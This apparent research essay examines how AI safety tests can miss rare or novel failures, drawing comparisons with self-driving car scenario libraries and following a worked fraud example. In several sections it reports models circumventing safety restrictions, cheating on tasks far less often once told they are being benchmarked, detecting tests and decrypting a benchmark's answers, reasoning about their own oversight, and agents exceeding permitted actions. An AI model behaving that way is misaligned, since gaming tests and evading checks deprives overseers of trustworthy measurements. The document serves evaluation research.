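Agents are harder to simulate because their next step depends on files and online services, so the researchers had another model imitate the tools. They used about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff and had a third model judge which of two sessions was real. At first, it mistook the simulated session for the real one only 11.6% of the time. That rose to 49.5%, almost the 50% expected from random guessing, once the model imitating the tools had the original session, the code, examples of past tool output and read-only access to online services.

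Outside researchers cannot access this traffic. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, instead made forecasts from WildChat, a public set of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Their forecasts were typically within about a factor of three of the real rates. But errors were about 37 times as large for six agent-related categories as for the rest, probably because WildChat contains mostly short chats.

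Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to rank models from several companies by how often a judging model found misbehaviour. Their ranking agreed with a published Petri ranking on 53 of 55 pairs of models. This is surprising because Petri's designers meant it to provoke rare, serious failures, while WildChat consists of everyday requests. Models that behave well in ordinary use may also behave well under pressure. Alternatively, Petri's overall score may mostly reflect common faults, such as invented facts, which would make it a weaker measure of serious faults than its scenarios suggest. Sheahan and Carroll do not know which explanation is right.

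Neither study compares a test suite with recorded cases of serious misuse. They measure how often a model gave a forbidden answer, but not whether anyone used the answer to cause harm. Catastrophic requests are also rare in real use. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling risky conversations and then correcting for it, which would amount to importance weighting.

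### Forecasting failures too rare to appear in a test

When Anthropic monitored internal use of Mythos 5.1, it found the model getting around safety restrictions in fewer than one in 10,000 completions. A random sample of 1,000 completions would have at least a 90% chance of containing no such case.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extract more information from each test prompt. A model's answers vary, so a prompt that it almost always refuses may still produce a harmful answer once in 100,000 tries. The researchers estimate this probability for each prompt instead of recording one pass or failure. They then examine how the riskiest prompts get riskier as the sample grows. Let Q(n) be the probability that only one prompt in n exceeds. For large n, they assume a straight line:

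$$-\ln\bigl(-\ln Q(n)\bigr) = c + d\,\ln n$$

The justification comes from extreme value theory, the same branch of statistics that traffic researchers use to estimate crashes from near misses. Jones and colleagues fit c and d to the ten riskiest prompts in the test and extend the line. With invented measurements for the first two rows, it works like this:

| Number of prompts | Chance that the riskiest one produces a harmful answer |
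|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 (measured) | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1 in 60 |

No prompt in the test would be likely to produce a harmful answer, but among 100,000 prompts at least one would produce one fairly readily. The forecast is sensitive to the measurements. If the second measurement had been 1 in 20,000, the last row would be about 1 in 160.

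To check the method, Jones and colleagues had an AI model write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 hazardous substances. From samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts, they forecast how risky the riskiest prompt would be among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or about 50-fold, so some of the remaining forecasts must have been very far off. Overall, the method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the prompts. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a model look safer than it is.

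Most of these experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little compute but misses other wordings of the same information. In 75% of cases in a smaller experiment with freely written answers, the method correctly predicted when the riskiest prompt would succeed more than half the time.

All of this assumes that test prompts and real prompts come from the same population. Attackers change their prompts when an attempt fails, and Jones and colleagues did not test what happens then. They also checked their forecasts only up to about 100,000 prompts, or 500,000 for one measure, while a popular model answers billions a day.

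### When models recognise the test

Even well-chosen test items can mislead if the model behaves differently because it can tell that it is being tested, an ability called evaluation awareness. Williams and colleagues measured this ability in GPT-5.2 in three ways. A separate copy of the model judged whether each conversation was a test, one monitor flagged reasoning in which the model stated that its alignment was being tested, and another flagged "metagaming", meaning reasoning about how the model is overseen.

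| Source of the conversation | Judged to be a test | Model's reasoning mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Simulation based on real use | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-Bench, a public coding test | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |

The judgements seemed to be based largely on obvious signs such as exam-style questions. Conversations from real use lack most of these signs, which is a strong reason to build tests from those conversations.

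A model's awareness that it is being tested can grow during training. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a researcher reports a rise from 2% to 20.6% between an early and a late version of one OpenAI model. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*, reports that Chinese models went from almost no awareness to nearly the American level within months. Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, lists Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro among these models.

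How much a model's behaviour changes when it recognises a test is harder to establish. In June 2026, Anthropic reported only modest effects for Claude Sonnet 5. For Mythos 5.2, released in November, it examined the model's internal workings during automated audits. In 43% of transcripts, it found evidence linking the model's awareness of a test to a concrete choice, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gives little indication of whether those choices made the model look safer or less safe, or by how much. Readers need that information to correct the audit results.

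Two experiments from the same month measured the effect directly. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) tested Fable 5.2, the same model as Mythos 5.2 with stricter safeguards, on a task that tempts it to cheat. It cheated in 34% of runs. The rate fell to 7% when the prompt began with a line stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line made little difference for Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. The experiment covered one task over a couple of days, and peralice calls the result very tentative.

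Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found a gap in the opposite direction, with all six models they studied making safe decisions less often in tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was being tested had no significant effect, but telling it the test's true purpose raised its score substantially, and telling it a false purpose lowered the score. The same effect may explain the change in Fable 5.2, since the added line mentioned behaviour and so hinted at the purpose. If so, testers need to find out what purpose a model infers for the test, as well as whether it detects the test.

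The main worry in a dangerous-capability evaluation is sandbagging, in which a model might deliberately do badly and so hide what it can do. Anthropic's monitoring of Mythos 5.1 found no case of this, but it also found the model unusually good at controlling what appears in its written reasoning. Anthropic takes this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. Awareness of being tested can also raise a score. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which Opus 4.6 recognised a public test of web research and decrypted the test's answers.

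### How the set-up changes the score

A score measures a model together with its tools, instructions and safeguards. If different set-ups give different scores for a dangerous capability, the highest score is usually the safest to rely on, because a determined attacker can also adapt the set-up.

Small changes to a test can reverse the ranking of two models. When Anthropic updated its version of the Virology Capabilities Test, Claude Opus 5's score fell from 0.59 to 0.55 and Claude Mythos 5's rose from 0.56 to 0.59, though Anthropic does not consider these differences meaningful.

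A model that refuses a dangerous question scores badly even if it knows the answer, so Anthropic ran several of its biology tests on an earlier version of Mythos 5.1 trained without the usual refusals. That version still refused occasionally. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, the tests of how the model behaves as an agent leave out the extra safeguards that protect the released product. Testing without safeguards reveals more about the model itself, but overstates how often a user of the product would get harmful help.

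A single score also does not show how consistent a model is. How much consistency matters for a dangerous capability depends on the user. Someone who can recognise a correct answer needs only one success, and a model that succeeds 10% of the time has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 independent tries. But if the user cannot recognise mistakes, the model must get every step right the first time, and at 90% per step it would complete ten steps without error only 35% of the time. Anthropic's red-teamers saw that users who knew how to challenge Mythos 5.1 caught more of its errors, while those who did not tended to carry the errors into their plans.

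## Which lessons from scenario libraries carry over to dangerous-capability testing?

Developers of general AI can borrow several testing practices from driving, but each relies on conditions that often have no equivalent in dangerous-capability testing, such as a limited operational design domain (ODD) or a long record of crashes. The biggest additional problem is that malicious users, unlike road hazards, look for whatever the tests missed.

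### State the domain of use before writing tests

A driving library starts from an operational design domain (ODD). In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) argues that general AI models need one too, because they have too many possible applications for anyone to evaluate their risk without it. Each intended application would get its own risk assessment, covering the people involved, the ways into the system and the assets at stake. Similarly, aviation regulators certify a particular aircraft design, not vehicles in general.

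This suits a bank that uses a model to answer customers' questions, but it is less useful against misuse, because the attacker chooses the application. The nearest equivalent for misuse is a threat model, which describes who might cause harm and how. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, requires developers to name the type of attacker, the route to harm and the AI capability that would help. For example, if the threat is a novice who gets stuck in the laboratory, a quiz on textbook facts is a poor test.

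A developer can enforce an operational design domain (ODD) but not a threat model. Waymo kept its cars away from roads likely to flood, and Koopman and Widen (2024) say a vehicle with no human driver must enforce its own operating limits. An AI developer can refuse requests and close accounts, but it can't make attackers behave as the threat model assumes. If it has published the model's weights (the numbers learned in training), others can run the model without those controls.

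### Report coverage and frequency separately

Test suites often give every category about the same number of items. *Risk-Adjusted Harm Scoring for Automated Red Teaming for LLMs in Financial Services* (2026) uses 989 prompts, with 28 to 31 in each of 34 categories. *The Anatomy of Conversational Scams* (2026) divides 18,648 simulated dialogues almost equally among ten types of fraud. The overall failure rate then depends on a mix the designers chose, as it does with the equal-thirds driving library.

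*ScamWorld* (2026) tests whether scam websites can deceive AI agents. English-language sites deceived the agents 25% of the time, compared with 15% to 22% for sites in other languages. The mix of scams explained the gap. A third of the English sites were investment scams, compared with 8% of those in other European languages, and within a single family of scams, the rates were close across languages.

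Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 benchmarks and found that 81% tested only risks defined in advance. Only 34% stated which risks they left out. Yu and colleagues estimate how often a model would fail in use by multiplying the share of harmful requests it fails to refuse by how common such requests are. Claude 3 Haiku, an older model, failed to refuse 2.2% of self-harm prompts and 4.9% of hateful ones. With real-world frequencies of 5 and 14 per 10,000 requests, that gives about 1 and 7 failures per 100,000 requests, so the difference between the categories grows from about twofold to sixfold.

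These frequencies come from ordinary conversations. They can help a developer predict common failures, but not how many people will ask for help with a rare crime once they learn the model provides it.

### Check the suite against fresh events and publish the miss rate

Waymo found that a quarter of the simulated collisions from its road tests fell outside its scenario library. An AI developer could calculate a similar figure by checking its dangerous-capability tests against incidents that happened after it wrote them.

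In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) compared 1,901 AI incidents with company filings instead of test suites, checking whether the companies involved had told American investors about that type of risk. With 24 risk types, half of the incidents belonged to a type the company had disclosed neither before the incident nor in its next filing. The share was 42% with seven broad domains and 26% when any disclosed AI harm counted as a match. A developer could nearly halve its miss rate by widening its categories, just as it could raise a coverage score, so it should publish the category list with the result.

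Apparent matches also need checking. Two people examined 94 incidents that seemed to match a disclosure and confirmed 89 of the matches. Similarly, a test suite might have a category called "fraud" but no task that resembles the fraud incident being matched to it.

More testing within the same categories cannot reveal what those categories leave out. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (Gaikwad, 2026) applies this point to both human and automated testers. It found that non-English prompts produced harms in a current model that English benchmarks had missed, and therefore recommends evaluators who work in different settings from the developers.

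### Compare the model with a defined reference performer

Waymo compared its driving system with a model of an attentive human driver. An uplift trial likewise compares people using an AI model with a group working without it. Testers need to hold that second group's training, time and tools constant, or the measured uplift will change with the group.

The reference should also stay the same between releases. If each model helps users complete four more of 100 test tasks than the last one did, no comparison between consecutive models looks alarming, but after ten releases users complete 40 more tasks.

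Koopman considers it valid to compare robotaxis with human drivers incident by incident, but not by net safety statistics. The case for looking at individual results is even stronger in capability testing, because a model that matches novices on average might still supply the one step they can't manage. Some abilities have no human equivalent, such as holding a thousand conversations with fraud victims at once, so comparisons between models and people should also include cost and scale.

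### Keep some tests unpublished

Developers can tune a model to a published test, as carmakers did with emissions tests. Test questions can also end up in training data by accident. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, raises this problem for any fixed set of questions. A model that has memorised the answers to a capability test looks more dangerous than it is. Training a model to refuse the exact prompts in a misuse test leads to a worse mistake, because the model then looks safer than it is.

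Private tests can reveal this tuning. If a model refuses 98% of the published prompts but only 85% of similar private ones, the published score is too favourable. These tests have to stay private, though. *FraudBench* (2026), which tests AI agents that defend a bank against fraud, left 43 tasks out of its reported runs but released them publicly, so later models could train on them.

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) argues that the design, scoring and difficulty of evaluations should ideally be open to inspection. A developer can do much of this by publishing the categories, scoring rules and some sample tasks, and letting an independent evaluator hold the remaining tasks. Tests about weapons need more secrecy because the questions and answers may themselves be dangerous.

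### Feed incidents back into the suite

Developers can use incident records to correct their view of which risks matter. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović et al., 2025) compared recorded AI incidents with the risks that developers listed for their models on Hugging Face, a model-sharing site. Malicious use made up 22% of the incidents but only 4% of the listed risks. Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation alone accounted for 15% of incidents.

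Safety engineers keep a hazard log, a running list of known hazards and the action taken on each. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, think AI developers are well placed to keep one because they already publish test results and safety concerns. Developers could also log attempts at misuse that their safeguards blocked. Blocked attempts are the closest equivalent to the near misses that Dietterich (2025), in *Can We Make Machine Learning Safe for Safety-Critical Systems?*, wants operators to detect, and they should far outnumber successful attacks.

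The record of AI incidents is limited. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) cites 362 recorded incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, and calls these figures severe underestimates because companies have commercial reasons not to report incidents and are legally required to report only serious ones. The increase could reflect wider use of AI or better reporting, so it doesn't show that each use has become more dangerous.

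### A worked example: assistance with fraud

Suppose a developer wants to test whether a model could help people commit fraud. Ma, Yanai and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Scam Scenarios*, provide a possible list of classes. They studied 102,054 reports that the public sent to BBB Scam Tracker between February 2024 and October 2025, and identified 18 scenarios in six groups:

| Group | Scenarios |
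|---|---|
| Consumer and service | Retail; insurance and warranty; e-commerce; financial services; technology and online services |
| Authority | Government; legal |
| Windfall | Lotteries; grants and aid; investment and trading; good deals |
| Extortion | Sextortion; hacking and data breaches |
| Employment | Fake job offers; unpaid labour |
| Relationship and trust | False romance or friendship leading to investment; charity; friends and relatives |

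The developer writes tasks for every scenario and reports results for each. Consumer and authority scams produced the most reports, but employment and extortion scams had the highest typical losses. A suite weighted only by number of reports would therefore underweight some of the most costly scams.

The developer next takes a random sample of 300 incidents reported after the suite was finished, and asks outsiders to sort them into the 18 scenarios. Suppose all 300 fit. If u is the share of incidents that belong to types missing from the list, Kalra and Paddock's formula for crash-free miles also gives the 95% upper limit on u:

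$$(1-u)^{300} = 0.05, \qquad u = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.0099$$

So up to 1% of incidents could still belong to unlisted types, or about 1,000 in a set of reports as large as the one Ma and colleagues studied. If six of the 300 had not fitted the list, the developer would publish a miss rate of 2%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.7% to 4.3%.

The 300 incidents may not be independent. Ma and colleagues linked more than 30% of incidents to campaigns that shared details such as phone numbers or web domains, and the largest campaign accounted for over 10%. If the sample contains only as much information as 200 independent ones would, the upper limit rises to 1.5%.

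Sorting the incidents adds more uncertainty. The researchers' clustering software left 36% of reports outside every cluster. At that rate, a person would have to decide whether about 109 of the 300 incidents fit, and the miss rate could drop to zero if that person accepted loose matches.

This check would never reveal some gaps. Members of the public report scams against themselves, so the list includes fake insurance policies but not false claims made to insurers. Another 300 reports from the same website would have the same gap, so the developer would also need incident reports from insurers, banks and the police.

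### Why the 1% limit fails when attackers adapt

The limit applies only if future fraud has the same mix of types as the sample. Suppose an unlisted type makes up 0.1% of fraud when the developer runs the check. There is a 74% chance that none of the 300 incidents belongs to it. The developer has trained the model to refuse help with the 18 listed scenarios, but the model still helps with this one. Fraudsters notice and copy each other, and the ratio of this type to all other fraud doubles every month:

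| Months after the check | Share of all fraud |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% |
| 3 | 0.8% |
| 6 | 6% |
| 10 | 51% |

The calculation was correct for the fraud that existed at the time, but the new type passes 1% in the fourth month. Exposure here grows wherever the safeguards fail, whereas in the risk formula for driving, a scenario's exposure did not depend on whether the car handled it well.

The average can therefore be misleading. Suppose a model helps with 90% of requests in one class, which makes up 0.5% of attempts, and with 1% of requests in every other class. The average is 1.4%, but attackers who find the weak class will succeed 90% of the time. A developer should report the worst class as well as the average.

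Fraudsters would probably switch at different speeds, since some scams need particular skills or contacts. But some fraudsters can evidently change their approach when it suits them. The largest campaign in Ma and colleagues' data used all 18 scenarios, and reports of tax-office impersonation peaked around the American filing deadline.

Repeated checks work much better than one. If the developer examined 300 new incidents every month, it would have a 99% chance of finding the new type by month three, when that type was still below 1%. But if reports took three months to arrive, the type would have reached 6% by the time the developer found it. Such a delay is realistic. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) describes an incident on 18 June 2026 that the developer detected on 11 August and disclosed on 24 September.

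### Ceilings, missing records and new abilities

Running more driving tests gives a more precise estimate of a crash rate, but running more capability tests can't prove that a model lacks an ability, because a better prompt or tool might still elicit it. A single success does prove that the model has the ability. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) therefore assesses whether developers can justify that their elicitation matches the effort real attackers would make. One developer received half marks for promising intensive elicitation without that justification.

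Rates become important again once a model has a dangerous ability, because safety then depends on how often the safeguards fail. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, contrast attacks on AI safeguards that succeed tens of percent of the time with engineering targets of one failure in a million operations or fewer, and add that the acceptable rate depends on the context. If one conversation in 100,000 is an attempt at misuse and one attempt in ten succeeds, misuse succeeds in one conversation per million. A service with a billion conversations a day would then have 1,000 successes daily, which might be tolerable for minor scams but not for weapons capable of mass casualties.

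The most serious outcomes also have no equivalent of a crash database. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization* examined 22 incidents in which AI agents went beyond what they were allowed to do. Only one happened in deployment, while 18 came from evaluations or internal tests and three from training or test environments that reached public services. Developers can learn from these incidents but can't use them to calculate the frequency of a catastrophe.

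Past incidents are also a weaker guide for general AI models than for cars. New driving software is used on mostly the same roads as the old version, but a new general model may enable a kind of attack that no earlier model could. A test suite could cover every past incident and still miss that attack. A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test, even if the questions have been kept private.

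### Does safety engineering offer the right model?

IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* compares how self-driving cars and chatbots fail. Neither can learn from examples of every possible situation, and both may behave differently after a small change, such as a different sun angle for a car or reordered words for a chatbot.

One objection is that such failures have little to do with dangerous capabilities, since a model that writes an effective scam for a fraudster has worked as the user wanted. McDermid and colleagues reply that car engineers already study harm from systems that work as designed, which is the subject of ISO 21448. But they also point out that these engineers assess a system in its context of use, while AI developers mostly test general abilities without one. Even an electric motor is hard to assess without knowing its use, because its risks depend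 on whether it drives one wheel or a whole axle.

Khlaaf would restore the context by assessing one application at a time. This approach is stronger for accidents because the same wrong answer can be harmless in a game and fatal in a hospital. For misuse, some testing of general abilities is still necessary because an attacker can use them in any application. Khlaaf treats deliberate threats as a kind of hazard that a safety assessment can include, but Feakins and colleagues note that engineers have traditionally kept safety and security cases separate.

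Government researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) have adopted the safety case anyway. Their *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments* sets out how a developer might argue that a model can't carry out dangerous cyberattacks, and cites the use of safety cases for autonomous vehicles, aircraft and nuclear plants. AISI has said that capability tests are enough only for risks that models are not yet able to pose, and has planned research on arguments for more advanced models. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) supports the method but concedes that open-ended use makes it particularly hard to predict whether and how a model will cause harm.

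Feakins and colleagues object that AI developers have borrowed the name but only part of the method. They argue that aircraft are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout development, not because they stay in the air during tests. AI developers could respond that they cannot design a model's abilities as precisely as an engineer designs a wing. Khlaaf agrees that a model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns. Feakins and colleagues answer that developers can still change the training data or methods, restrict who uses the model and monitor it after release. Those measures don't depend on the test suite anticipating every attack.

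The contrast with driving is also partly overstated. Koopman and Widen argue that addressing a list of identified hazards is not enough even for a driverless car, because it operates in an open world. In *Quick Look At Redefining Safety*, Koopman (2025) asks who would prevent deliberate abuse of an autonomous system and who would handle its departure from the intended environment. A car developer can at least make the vehicle stop when it leaves its ODD. A general model needs some equivalent, such as refusing a request or suspending an account, and testers should attack those controls as hard as they test the model's abilities.
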